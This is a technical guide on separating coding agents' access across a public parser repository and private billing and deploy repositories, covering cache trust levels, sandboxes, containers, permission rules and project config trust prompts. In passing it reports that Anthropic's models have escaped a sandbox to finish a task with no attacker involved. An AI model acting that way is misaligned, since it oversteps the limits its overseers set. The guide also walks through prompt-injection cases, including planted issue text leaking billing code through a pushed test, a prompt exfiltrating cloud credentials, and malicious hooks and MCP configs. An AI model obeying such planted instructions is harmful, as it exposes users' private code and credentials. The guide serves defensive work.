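| Trust level of the run | What the level stands for | Whose saved files the run can see |
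|---|---|---|
| merged | Content that passed review and is in the default branch | merged |
| approved | Pull requests that reviewers have approved | approved, merged |
| unapproved | Open pull requests without approval | unapproved, approved, merged |
| none | Workflows with no minimum trust level | All four levels |

Each level has its own git branch inside the folder. Before the agent starts, a script switches to the branch for the run's level and merges in the branches of all higher levels, keeping the higher level's version in any conflict. After the agent finishes, another script saves its changes to that branch only. The agent sees ordinary files throughout.

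Suppose one agent sorts parser's new issues at level "none", another prepares releases at level "merged", and both use the same cache. The sorting agent can read the release agent's notes, but the release agent never sees the sorting agent's. An instruction planted in an issue therefore cannot reach the release agent through these files.

The key for each saved copy also includes a short hash of the workflow's policy, which covers blocked users, the minimum trust level and the permitted repositories. If the developer also lets a parser workflow read the billing repository, the hash changes. The workflow should then start without its old files, so notes written under one set of permissions don't carry over to another.

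The design has two weak points during an upgrade. If a folder has no record of who wrote its files, the setup script puts them on the "merged" branch, the most trusted of the four. The list of keys used to find a saved copy ends with the bare prefix `memory-`, which matches every trust level and policy. GitHub keeps this fallback for old caches and says a future version must remove it. Until then, as the specification is written, the fallback could restore files saved under an earlier policy. Deleting old caches before upgrading, and again after a policy change, avoids both problems.

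Trust levels do not keep data secret, because a run at level "none" can read everything. GitHub tells users not to store sensitive data in cache memory. Sensitive data includes summaries, since a note describing billing's code can reveal as much as the code itself. The underlying principle is that restrictions on data carry forward to anything derived from it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) traces this principle to the generation of access-control policies that includes the Chinese wall. A company that wants agents to keep notes on private projects should separate the storage by group first, and then by trust level within each group.

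### Project, group, task or user

The remaining choice is how much one namespace should cover. For a company with twelve projects, the options compare as follows:

| One namespace per | Routes inside a session | What later sessions inherit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 132 | Notes and caches from every project | A planted note can reach any project |
| Group of three | 6 | The group's notes and caches | The most open project exposes the other two |
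| Project | 0 | The project's notes and caches | Work on several projects needs several sessions |
| Task that needs two projects | 2 | Nothing by default | Someone has to list the projects each time |

A namespace per user requires the least setup, but it recreates the ambient authority that makes planted instructions dangerous. A namespace per project is the safest permanent option and suits most work on a single repository. For work across several repositories, a namespace per task is better than a permanent group because the routes between them disappear when the task ends.

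The developer can combine these approaches. Memory, caches and logs stay separate for each project. Each task gets a temporary namespace containing only the projects it needs, and the inventory determines which combinations of projects the harness allows. User-level files hold only text the developer wrote, and agents can read these files but not change them.

For the bug fix, the harness would put parser and billing in one namespace and leave deploy out, so the agent would have no name for it. Any notes the agent writes in that session could contain both billing's private code and text planted by a stranger. The harness should discard the notes when the session ends, unless the developer reads them and decides which project they belong to.

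## Enforcing the separation on a developer's machine

A harness can check the file names in a tool call, but it cannot check every file that a command such as `pytest` opens while running. The operating system handles every attempt to open a file, so it can enforce the separation for any command.

By default, the operating system does not enforce the separation between projects, because it grants file access by user account, and a project's tests run under the same account as the developer's editor. A sandbox adds a second limit that applies to one process and any processes it starts.

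### Namespaces and bubblewrap on Linux

Linux sandboxes rely on a kernel feature that is also called a namespace. According to Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*, each one wraps a system-wide resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy. Linux has eight types, and four of them do most of the work here:

| Type | What the processes inside get | Effect on a command in parser |
|---|---|---|
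| Mount | Their own directory tree | It can open only files in folders attached to that tree |
| Network | Their own network devices and ports | It has no route to the internet unless the sandbox provides one |
| Process (PID) | Their own list of processes | It can't find the developer's other programs |
| User | Their own user and group IDs | Any administrator rights it holds inside don't apply outside |

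Creating most types of namespace requires administrator rights, but since Linux 3.8 any user can create a user namespace. A sandbox program can create one first, then use the rights it has inside it to create the other types. Ubuntu 24.04 and later block this by default, so Anthropic tells Claude Code users on those versions to add a security profile that permits it.

Claude Code sets up its Linux sandbox with a program called bubblewrap. According to its documentation, bubblewrap starts with an empty directory tree held in memory. The calling program then attaches the folders that a sandboxed command needs, each as read-only or writable. If the caller requests a network namespace, the command gets only a loopback device, which it can use to connect to itself.

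Bubblewrap has no built-in security policy, so the protection depends entirely on what the caller attaches to the sandbox. If the caller attaches the whole disk, the sandboxed command can read all of it. Attaching a socket, a file through which programs exchange data, can be just as serious, because a system service at the other end may run commands outside the sandbox.

A mount namespace also doesn't copy files, so if the caller attaches parser's real folder as writable, every change the agent makes there appears on the developer's disk immediately.

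### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt, the sandbox framework built into macOS, blocks access to files instead of hiding them. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a review of the open-source package behind Claude Code's sandbox, explains that the package starts each command under a Seatbelt profile, a list of rules. Codex does the same, according to OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details* (2025). Billing's folder stays in its usual place, but macOS refuses to open it if the profile forbids access.

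The two systems also differ in when they apply a rule. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes how the package protects sensitive files, such as git hooks, from changes. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so it also protects repositories the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the package lists the files to protect at launch. This list reliably covers the project's top folder, but it can miss copies in subfolders and leaves out anything created later in the session.

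### One command from parser to billing

Suppose the developer keeps the repositories in `~/work/parser`, `~/work/billing` and `~/work/deploy`. A planted instruction leads a parser session to run a command that prints `../billing/rates.py`.

Without a sandbox, the operating system opens the file because the developer's account has permission to read it. Billing's code then enters the context of a session that has read text written by a stranger.

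Now suppose the harness runs the command through bubblewrap and attaches only parser's folder and the system folders that contain programs. Linux follows the path from parser up to `work` and looks there for `billing`. But `work` contains only `parser` in this directory tree, so the command fails with "No such file or directory" even though the attacker guessed the path correctly. A link inside parser that points to billing would also fail, because its target does not exist in the tree.

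The command fails one step later under a Seatbelt profile that blocks reading billing. macOS finds the file but does not let the command open it, and the command reports "Operation not permitted".

Claude Code's default sandbox is looser than this example. Anthropic says it lets a command read nearly the whole computer but write only to the working folder and a few others. The command could therefore read billing's file but not change it. The developer can block the read by denying reads in `~/work` and allowing them in `~/work/parser`, since the narrower path takes precedence. This is safer than a rule that names billing, because it also covers repositories added later.

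### What the sandbox leaves out

*Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all now have a built-in sandbox. An agent may still act outside its sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, is off by default, doesn't run on native Windows, and covers only shell commands and the processes they start.

Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's own deny-read rule doesn't stop the agent from reading billing's file with the Read tool. Claude Code checks that tool against its permission rules instead. A permission rule that denies reading a path applies to both the Read tool and shell commands, because Claude Code also adds such rules to the sandbox's configuration.

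Local MCP servers and hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at set points, such as after an edit) also run outside the shell sandbox, with the developer's full access. Permission rules can control whether the agent calls an MCP server's tool, but not which files the server then opens. If the developer installs a server that searches local files, a parser session could use it to get text from billing even when the shell sandbox is working correctly.

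Shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may ask to retry it unsandboxed, and an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry. If a package the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code runs all commands unsandboxed. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off the retry, and setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. Both are worth using on any machine that holds more than one group's projects.

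Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* traces this weakness to the design. A process outside the sandbox decides which commands to run inside it, so a persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval can let a command run outside it. Anthropic has also seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

A developer can close most of these gaps by using the package on its own to run all of Claude Code inside the same kind of sandbox, which then covers the file tools, MCP servers and hooks. But Claude Code needs write access to its configuration folder in the developer's home directory, and that folder contains settings that apply to every project. Each group should therefore have its own configuration folder, with writes to the settings files blocked.

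### Worktrees separate files, not repositories

Developers who run several agents at once often give each its own git worktree, an extra working folder attached to an existing repository. Two agents can then edit different branches of the parser repository without overwriting each other's files.

The worktrees still share one `.git` directory. According to Git's documentation, each added worktree points back to the main one's directory, and all worktrees share the repository's branches and, by default, its configuration file. An agent in one worktree can therefore read anything committed on any branch and move a branch that another agent depends on.

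A sandbox can't fully separate worktrees without breaking git. Anthropic says that when the working folder is a linked worktree, Claude Code's sandbox allows writes to the shared `.git` directory because `git commit` has to update it. The sandbox still blocks changes to the hooks and configuration file there.

This matters even within parser, whose GitHub repository is public. Suppose a maintainer has committed an unreleased security fix to a local branch, and an agent in another worktree is sorting strangers' issues. An instruction planted in an issue could lead that agent to read the fix and describe it in a comment before users have received the update. The issue-sorting agent should work in a separate clone fetched from GitHub, which would not contain the local branch. Worktrees are fine for parallel tasks with the same level of trust.

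### Why file limits and network limits depend on each other

Limiting which files a session can read does not alone protect the files its task needs. A session working on billing must be able to read billing's code, and with an open network connection it could send that code anywhere.

A network limit alone is also weak. If a sandboxed command can write anywhere on the disk, it can change a file that an unsandboxed program with normal network access will later run, such as the script that runs whenever a new terminal opens. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that filesystem and network limits are each weak without the other and concludes that a sandbox needs both.

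In February 2026, a researcher on an internal Anthropic security exercise tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic reports that Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeated runs. The instruction came from the user, so it didn't look like an attack. Either a file limit that excluded the credentials or a network limit that blocked the server would have stopped the theft, and using both protects the data if one is set up incorrectly.

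On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. On both systems, the proxy checks each address against a list of allowed domains and makes the permitted connections.

This arrangement breaks some tools. Most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed address. On Linux, `localhost` inside the sandbox refers only to the sandbox, so billing's tests couldn't reach a test database running elsewhere on the developer's machine.

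### Four boundaries compared

Besides sandboxing shell commands, the developer can run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, or give each task its own cloud environment.

| Boundary | What it shares with the developer's machine | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around shell commands | The kernel, and everything the harness does outside the sandbox | Some tools fail or have to run without protection |
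| Container around the whole agent | The kernel and any mounted folders | Someone has to maintain the image; building other containers inside it weakens it |
| Virtual machine | Mounted folders | Startup time and memory; security software can't see inside |
| Separate cloud environment for each task | No local files | A subscription or servers; the code leaves the machine |

The shell sandbox takes the least effort, and Anthropic reports that it cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Its main drawback is that some tools don't work inside it, including Docker, which many projects use to build and run containers. Claude Code lets the developer exclude such a tool from the sandbox, but the tool then runs with full access and can act on files that the agent wrote. A project that relies on Docker should therefore use a different boundary.

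A container uses the same Linux namespaces to enclose the entire agent, including its file tools, MCP servers and hooks. If the developer mounts only parser's folder, none of them can open billing. But containers share the host's kernel (the-gigi, 2026, *cc deep dive 12 lock him up*), so an attacker could escape the container through a kernel flaw.

More often, the developer weakens a container to make the agent work. GitHub notes that many coding agents expect full access to the machine and break in a simple container. For these agents, its workflows have a more permissive mode that gives the container read and write access to the home directory. GitHub runs the container on a virtual machine, so the home directory isn't the developer's. On a laptop, the same mode would expose every repository in the developer's home directory. An agent that has to build its own containers creates a similar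 problem, because its container would need a privileged mode that greatly weakens the isolation, according to a contributor to Docker's blog.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. Anthropic first shipped Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, entirely inside one. The agent could see only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder on the computer. Any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies' security software also couldn't inspect the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, though this isn't live monitoring.

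Small virtual machines have made this option more practical for coding. Docker's *Claude Code* documents a command that starts the agent in a sandbox for one project folder, so it is easy to give each project its own sandbox. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine with its own Docker engine, so an agent can build containers without privileged access to the developer's machine. The-gigi describes the startup time as close to a container's. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released prototypes with an approach like Cowork's later design. The prototypes run every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a separate Linux sandbox that can reach only the folders and hosts the user allows.

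If a sandbox copies the agent's changes back to the project folder, the copied files are a path back to the host. Docker's claim that its sandboxes leave "no path back to the host" is therefore too strong for a sandbox that works this way.

It isn't clear how much safety a separate kernel adds in practice. Anthropic reports that the established components in its products, including virtual machines and system call filters, have held up, while the parts it wrote around them have failed. This is only one company's experience, but it suggests that developers should worry more about what they mount and allow than about whether to use a container or a virtual machine. A separate kernel is easier to justify when the agent runs code from strangers, who may be trying to exploit a kernel flaw.

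A cloud environment for each task separates projects more completely because the other projects are not on its disk, so a parser session would have no local copy of billing. Claude Code on the web starts each session in its own isolated environment and keeps the real git credentials outside it. When the agent pushes a change, a proxy checks that it is going to the permitted branch before adding the real credential. The developer has to be willing to put the code on another company's servers, although the model provider receives every file the agent reads with any of these boundaries.

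Running an agent on a separate machine does not make up for giving it a broad credential. The GitLost agent had such a credential, and it ran in a GitHub Actions job rather than on a developer's laptop.

### Files that come back out

Each of these boundaries has to let the agent's work out for the developer to use. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that in 2026 Pillar Security found cases where a trusted program outside the sandbox acted on files that an agent had written inside it, even though the sandboxes had enforced their limits correctly.

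The design rule is to treat everything an agent writes as untrusted input to other programs, because editors, git tools and build systems take settings from a project's files and run some of them as code.

The agent should therefore work in its own clone of each of the three repositories, not in the folder the developer's editor has open. The developer should read the changes as a plain diff before bringing them over. Until someone has reviewed the changes, the tests should run only inside the boundary, because running them outside would give the agent's code the developer's full access.

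The rule also applies between projects. Billing depends on parser, so billing's build runs parser's code. If a planted instruction leads an agent to add harmful code to parser, the sandbox around the parser session won't stop that code from running later inside billing's boundary. Only a review of the parser change before billing adopts the new version can prevent this.

### Choosing a boundary for each group

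Parser needs the strongest isolation from the developer's machine, even though its code is the least secret, because strangers can write there and the other two repositories are on the same disk. For deploy, the credentials inside the boundary matter more than the boundary itself. Running the agent in a virtual machine protects the laptop, but an agent that holds a production key can still damage production.

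| Group | Suitable boundary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| parser | A cloud environment for each task | Strangers' text and code stay off the machine that holds billing and deploy, and uploading public code reveals nothing |
| billing | A container around the whole agent, with only billing mounted | Few outsiders can write there, but the boundary has to cover file tools and MCP servers as well as shell commands |
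| deploy | A virtual machine with only deploy mounted and no production credentials | The agent can propose changes to the settings, and a person applies them |
| parser and billing together, for the bug fix | A temporary virtual machine with fresh clones of both and a strict network limit | Deploy is out of reach, but a stranger's text and private code share a session, so the network limit has to help prevent a leak |

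## Default permissions inside a project and outside it

A boundary limits what a session can reach. Within it, the harness still has to determine which actions go ahead and which need the developer's approval. Most of these decisions come from defaults, because nobody writes a rule for every file and command.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

A permission rule names a tool and usually a pattern for what the tool acts on. In Claude Code, `Bash(git log *)` covers shell commands that begin with `git log`, and `Read(~/work/deploy/**)` covers reading anything in the deploy folder. An allow rule lets a matching action run without a prompt, an ask rule prompts the user first, and a deny rule blocks the action.

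Several rules can match one action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Anthropic explains that the first matching rule applies, however specific the others are. If the developer denies `git push *` and allows `git push origin fix-rounding`, the agent cannot push that branch. Claude Code uses the same order for rules from different settings files, so a deny rule in the developer's own settings overrides an allow rule in a project's settings.

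This makes deny rules dependable but unsuitable for blocking everything except one folder. Suppose the developer denies reading `~/work/**` and allows reading `~/work/parser/**`. The deny rule also matches every file in parser, so the agent's file tools cannot open any of them. The same two paths work as sandbox settings, where the narrower path takes precedence.

In Codex's permission profiles, a beta feature described in OpenAI's *Permissions*, a file rule for a narrower path generally overrides one for a broader path. A developer can therefore deny `~/work` and grant write access to `~/work/parser`. If two entries name the same path, deny takes precedence over write, and write over read. For network addresses, a deny entry always takes precedence.

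When no rule matches an action, Claude Code's permission mode determines what happens. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Manual mode runs only reads without asking, while `dontAsk` blocks anything the developer has not approved in advance. The `bypassPermissions` mode runs almost everything, although deny rules still apply. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the developer.

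Since version 2.1.283, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode unless a setting changes this. A deny rule applies regardless of what the agent has read, but a classifier can misjudge. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises against using it in place of review for sensitive work. The developer should therefore not rely on auto mode to block access to deploy.

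Rules for shell commands match the command's text, so a rule against `git push` catches the usual form but can miss the same push written differently. Without the sandbox, a rule against reading a file also misses a script that opens the file. Allow rules can also cover more than the developer meant. `Bash(git *)` approves pushes as well as harmless commands such as `git log`. Command rules are useful for steering an agent's normal behavior, but a limit that must hold against a planted instruction needs the sandbox.

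### A grid of defaults for the example

For the bug fix, suppose the developer starts the session in parser and adds billing to it. These defaults would suit the task:

| Action | Current project (parser) | Added project (billing) | Every other project (including deploy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Write | Allow | Ask | Deny |
| Run | Allow in a sandbox | Ask, then run in a sandbox | Deny |
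| Push | Ask | Ask | Deny |
| Connect | Allow listed hosts, ask about others | Allow only hosts on both projects' lists | Deny |

**Read.** The agent cannot fix parser without reading it, and the code is public anyway. Billing is private, but the developer chose to expose it by adding it to the session, so a prompt for every file would be redundant. The task does not need deploy, so an attempt to read it is probably a mistake or the result of a planted instruction. The harness should refuse without prompting the developer, who might approve out of habit.

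Git makes edits in the parser project easy to inspect and undo, so asking permission for them adds little. The agent should ask before its first edit in billing, because developers often add a second project only for reference. Edits in deploy aren't part of this task, and a changed settings file there could reach production the next time someone pushes that repository.

**Run.** The agent has to run parser's tests many times as it works, and the sandbox limits what their code can do. Billing's tests also run parser's code, including the agent's latest changes, with access to private source files, so the developer should know when the agent starts running them. Deploy's scripts may act on production, so the agent should not run them.

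**Push.** A push to parser publishes the change immediately, and deleting it later does not remove copies that other people have made. A push to billing stays private, but it can start automated builds and reach colleagues' machines. In both cases, the harness should show the developer the changes. A push to deploy could alter production settings, so the harness should refuse it by default.

**Connect.** Parser's build needs a package registry and perhaps a few other hosts. An unfamiliar host may be legitimate, so the agent should ask before connecting to one while the session holds only public code. Once the session includes billing, any connection could send billing's code out, even one made by a command in parser, so the stricter rule in billing's column should apply to the whole session. Addresses that belong to other projects, such as deploy's production servers, should be blocked even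 if the developer's laptop can reach them.

If approval to edit files or run commands in billing lasts until the session ends, the whole bug fix needs four prompts. The developer approves the first edit in billing, the first test run there, and one push to each repository.

### What Claude Code and Codex ship with

The Claude Code defaults below describe a terminal session in auto mode and come from documentation that covers version 2.1.324. The Codex defaults describe local use and come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and from *Permissions*, which refers to version 0.138.0.

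| Default | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off | On |
| Read the current project | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read other projects | Prompt before the first read outside the session's folders | Apparently allowed |
| Write in the current project | No routine prompts | Allowed, except in protected folders such as `.git` |
| Write in other projects | Depends on the permission mode | Needs approval |
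| Run commands | Classifier reviews most commands | Allowed inside the sandbox |
| Push | Classifier reviews it | Needs approval, because the network is off |
| Connect | No sandbox limit until the developer turns the sandbox on | Off for commands |

According to OpenAI's documentation, the standard Codex setup allows writes only inside the workspace. The documentation also includes an example profile that denies reads of the rest of the disk, which suggests that the standard setup allows those reads.

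Codex protects `.git` as read-only, so an agent should need approval to commit as well as to push. For folders without version control, Codex recommends read-only mode. Codex's web search tool still works when network access is off, but by default it returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to instructions planted on live pages, but that developers should still treat the results as untrusted.

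In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier trusts the working folder and the git remotes configured when the session began, and treats any remote added later as external. This helps against an instruction to push code to an attacker's server. However, parser's remote is a public repository, so it is reasonable to trust it with parser's code but not with billing's.

The two products also handle network access differently. When the developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, its list of allowed domains starts empty. In auto mode, the agent names any extra hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them. Codex starts with the network off, but turning it on gives commands unrestricted access unless the developer also sets up domain rules, so a developer who turns it on to download one package may allow far more access than intended.

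Defaults can change with an update. Until version 2.1.324, a developer who turned on Claude Code's sandbox also got automatic approval for most sandboxed commands. Anthropic has since made that a separate choice. A team that depends on a particular default should write it into its settings.

The developer can fill in the same table for Cursor, VS Code with Copilot or Google's command-line agent from the current documentation. Reads by file tools and reads by shell commands are worth checking separately, because different parts of a product may control them.

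### Why a limit on writing does not keep billing private

Suppose the developer works only on parser, has not added billing, and keeps both repositories on one disk. The sandbox lets commands write to parser and read most of the machine. A planted instruction in a parser issue could then expose billing's code in three steps:

1. The agent runs a command that reads a file in billing, which the sandbox permits.
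2. The agent copies part of that file into a test in parser, which is an ordinary edit in the current project.
3. The agent pushes the branch for the bug fix, which publishes the test.

Billing's code becomes public even though the limit on writing works and the agent writes only inside parser. To prevent this, the developer has to block the agent from reading billing or catch the copied code before the push.

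Codex would ask for approval at the third step, but the developer would have to notice a few lines of billing's code in a parser test. Blocking the first step is more reliable because it does not depend on anyone recognizing the code.

*Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont help page updated in August 2026, says "the most common mistake" is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. The university gives no figures for how common it is, but the mistake is easy to make because "sandbox" suggests a closed space.

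Claude Code has a setting for the first step, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`. It stops the built-in file tools from reading outside the session's folders in every permission mode. If the sandbox is also on, commands run inside it can't read the developer's home folder or other places where user files are normally stored, such as `/home`, `/Users` and `/mnt`, except for the session's own folders and the few configuration files that git and Claude Code need. In auto mode, the developer can also turn the setting on from the prompt that appears before the first outside read.

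The setting is weaker without the sandbox, because Claude Code prompts only for file-reading commands it recognizes and commands it cannot trace. It may not prompt for a test whose own code opens billing's file. Anthropic also offers a matching setting for writes, which covers the built-in editing tools, while the sandbox handles shell commands. A project's files can turn on either block but cannot turn off one that the developer has set.

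In Codex, the developer can use OpenAI's example profile, which blocks access to the whole disk except the current workspace and a minimal set of system files. If any loaded configuration file still contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, or the developer starts Codex with the `--sandbox` option, Codex ignores the profile and uses the older system. An organization can prevent this by centrally managing which profiles its developers may use.

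Codex profiles do not govern MCP servers or app connectors, so a GitHub tool with a broad token could still fetch billing's code.

### What adding a second directory grants

In Claude Code, adding a directory lets the agent read the files there without prompts, and edits follow the same permission mode as edits in the original project. If the sandbox is on, the agent's commands can write there too. A developer who adds the billing directory so that the agent can check how billing code calls one function therefore also opens that directory to changes.

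To keep billing read-only, the developer can add a deny rule for `Edit(~/work/billing/**)`. The sandbox applies this rule to scripts too, as it does with rules against reading. For the bug fix, the developer can keep the rule while the agent works on parser and remove it when the billing part begins. Claude Code applies the change from the next tool call. An ask rule would match the grid more closely, but it can produce many prompts when the agent edits many files.

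Codex similarly distinguishes two kinds of entry in a permission profile. A directory the developer adds as a workspace root gets the same rules as the session's own project, which usually means write access. If the developer instead lists billing's path with the value `read`, commands can open its files but cannot change them.

The other question is whether the added project can bring its own settings. In Claude Code this depends on how the developer adds it:

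| Method | File access | What else Claude Code loads from the directory |
|---|---|---|
| `--add-dir` at launch, or `/add-dir` during a session | Read and write | Skills, commands and sub-agent definitions, with a few plugin settings |
| `additionalDirectories` in a settings file | Read and write | None of these |

With the first method, Claude Code also loads the added project's instruction files, but only if the developer sets an environment variable, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Hooks and most other settings come only from the project where the session started.

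A developer whose work needs both parser and billing has a reason to start in billing, because a session started in parser takes its settings from a project that accepts outside contributions. But if the developer then adds parser with `--add-dir`, skills written by parser's contributors still load into a session that holds private code. Listing parser in a settings file instead avoids both problems.

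That entry should go in billing's local settings file, because an entry in the developer's user settings would give sessions in every project, including deploy, access to parser. Git must not track the local file. If it does, Claude Code treats the file as supplied by the repository, and the block on outside reads still applies to directories that only the repository has added.

Claude Code also has a `/cd` command, which moves a session to another project. The agent cannot use it, but a developer moving from parser to billing might, expecting a fresh start. Anthropic explains that the new project's settings replace most of the old ones, but the session keeps its conversation and any directories the developer added. Environment variables from the old project's settings also stay in effect. If the agent read a stranger's issue in parser, that issue is therefore still in its context when it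 starts work on billing. Starting a new session avoids this.

### Open or closed defaults

Permissive defaults interrupt users less often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents the classifier as a way to spare users unwanted interruptions while still blocking actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Developers who get fewer prompts may also read each one more carefully.

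Open defaults also make it easier to refactor code across projects. When the agent renames a function in parser, it can find and update every call in billing, even if no one has listed the affected projects. This helps most when the developer does not know which projects use the function.

OpenAI makes the whole `~/development` folder writable for its own agents, so Codex can work across the repositories there. Network access is more restricted, with expected destinations allowed and unfamiliar ones requiring approval. A separate reviewing agent handles eligible approval requests.

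This arrangement can work well if the projects in the folder have similar contributors and secrets, but in the example they do not. If the developer made all of `~/work` writable, a parser session could edit the local copy of deploy despite the network limit, and the developer might later push that edit along with other work. The three-step leak would also remain possible, because a push to parser's usual repository is an expected connection.

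Closed defaults also have drawbacks. Each time a task needs another project, someone has to add it, and the agent may waste time on a failed read before the developer notices. Tools may also break when they cannot find shared configuration files. If these problems happen often, developers may switch to `bypassPermissions`, which protects them less than a moderate default they would have kept.

Most developers, though, usually don't need a second project in a session. Suppose a developer runs twenty sessions a week and two of them need both parser and billing. With closed defaults, the developer has to run two extra commands. Open defaults give the other eighteen sessions access to projects they don't need, and any of those sessions could expose or change something the developer wasn't working on.

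The best compromise is to let an agent work freely in its current project but block access to other projects by default. Most of its reads, edits and test runs happen in the current project, so this removes most permission prompts without exposing the others. A team can reasonably allow open access across a group of similar projects, as OpenAI does with its development folder.

The following settings come close to the grid. In Claude Code they belong in the developer's user settings, where they apply to every project.

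| Default | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No reads in other projects | `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, with the sandbox on | A profile that denies the disk and reopens the workspace |
| No writes in other projects | `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, with the sandbox on | The same profile, though the agent can still request approval |
| Tests run without prompts | Sandbox on, with `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` | Standard behavior |
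| A prompt before each push | An ask rule for `Bash(git push *)` | Standard behavior while the network is off |
| Connections to listed hosts only | A short `allowedDomains` list, with `strictAllowlist` | Domain rules in the profile, with its network proxy on |

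## What a project's own files may change

The defaults described so far come from the developer's own settings, but a repository can also carry instructions and settings for the agent. In the parser repository, anyone can change them if a maintainer accepts the edit, so the developer has to decide which ones should take effect.

### Advice, permissions and programs

Some of these files contain advice for the model, such as how to run the tests. Others change what the agent may do without asking, or specify a program for the harness to start. Permission entries have two rows in this table because removing a permission is much safer than granting one.

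| Effect | Typical source | When it should take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the model | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, rule files, the text of a skill | Once the developer trusts the project |
| Removes a permission | Deny and ask rules | At once |
| Grants a permission | Allow rules, extra directories | Once the developer approves that grant |
| Starts a program | Hooks, MCP server lists | Once the developer has seen the command, and again if it changes |

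Users don't need to approve each line of advice in a project's files, because the agent can act on it only with permissions the session already has. Snowflake's *Security* describes an agent application, CoCo Desktop, that ignores even AGENTS.md until the user trusts the workspace. That is a sensible default for a newly downloaded project.

Programs that a project's files can start, such as hooks and local MCP servers, need more care because they run outside Claude Code's shell sandbox, and a malicious one does its damage whether or not the model is misled. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, the Miasma worm used seven configuration files to launch the same malware installer. The files were for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers.

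A setting can do more than its name suggests. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records a flaw in Codex's `notify` setting, which names a program that shows notifications. A project's file could set it, and Codex then ran the program with the user's full privileges when the agent finished a turn. Some environment variables can be just as misleading, because they change which program a command runs. A harness should therefore sort settings by what they can cause, whatever file they are in.

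### What a trust prompt covers

Many agents combine these decisions by asking only whether the developer trusts the folder. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules at once, but applies its allow rules, extra directories, plugin sources and most environment variables only after the developer accepts. In a blog post on the loading order, Crosley writes that hooks also come after the trust decision. By accepting the prompt for parser, the developer may therefore let commands run without approval, give the agent access to other folders and start programs, without having read the files involved.

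Anthropic says that MCP servers listed in a project's `.mcp.json` file have their own approval prompt. But the security company Adversa AI found that a repository could include settings that approved its own server, which then started as soon as the developer trusted the folder. An earlier trust prompt had mentioned these servers and offered to continue without them, but version 2.1 replaced it with a general safety question.

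According to a post on the blog fixvibecode, Anthropic declined to treat this as a flaw because it considers trusting a folder to be consent to the project's full configuration. The same post reports that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, shows what is about to run and lets the user refuse individual servers. Gemini CLI's prompt is the better design because a developer can't meaningfully consent to a program that the prompt doesn't mention.

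Some runs show no trust prompt. Anthropic disables the trust check when a script runs Claude Code with the `-p` option, and Google's *Trusted Folders* documents an environment variable that marks the workspace as trusted for one session. An automated job that handles pull requests from strangers therefore needs some other protection.

A folder can also stay trusted after its files change. Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line agent, stores each trust decision as a folder path and an answer, with no record of what the folder contained. If someone later adds a hook to parser, the developer's next `git pull` brings it into a folder that is already trusted. Claude Code reloads most settings during a session, including hooks and permissions, so a developer who checks out a stranger's branch to review it could activate that branch's settings in an open session. Reviewing the branch in a separate, untrusted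 clone is safer.

### Parent folders and added projects

That clone has to be in a folder that doesn't inherit trust. IBM's *Workspace trust* explains that users of Bob, IBM's coding agent, can trust either the current folder or its parent, and that trusting the parent covers every folder inside it. If the developer trusts `~/work`, they also trust parser, billing, deploy and anything cloned there later.

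In Qwen Code, marking a folder as untrusted overrides trust in its parent, but someone has to remember to mark each new clone. A common mistake is to start Claude Code in the home directory and accept the trust prompt, but that trust lasts only for the session. For folders with mixed contents like `~/work`, the developer should trust each repository separately.

The developer may also add parser to a session that started in billing. In any product, adding a project should give the agent access to the project's files without activating the project's settings. In the code editor Zed, each open folder needs its own trust decision unless a parent folder already has one. Claude Code shows its trust prompt for the folder where the session starts, but an added project can still bring its own skills.

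Claude Code's cloud sessions come close to this rule. When a session has several repositories, it starts in the folder above them and ignores almost everything in their committed settings. This also removes some protection. A deny rule committed to the billing repository no longer applies once the session also includes the parser repository. To keep the deny rule in force, the company would have to put it in the settings it manages centrally through Anthropic's servers, which can apply to cloud sessions.

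### Programs that ran before the prompt

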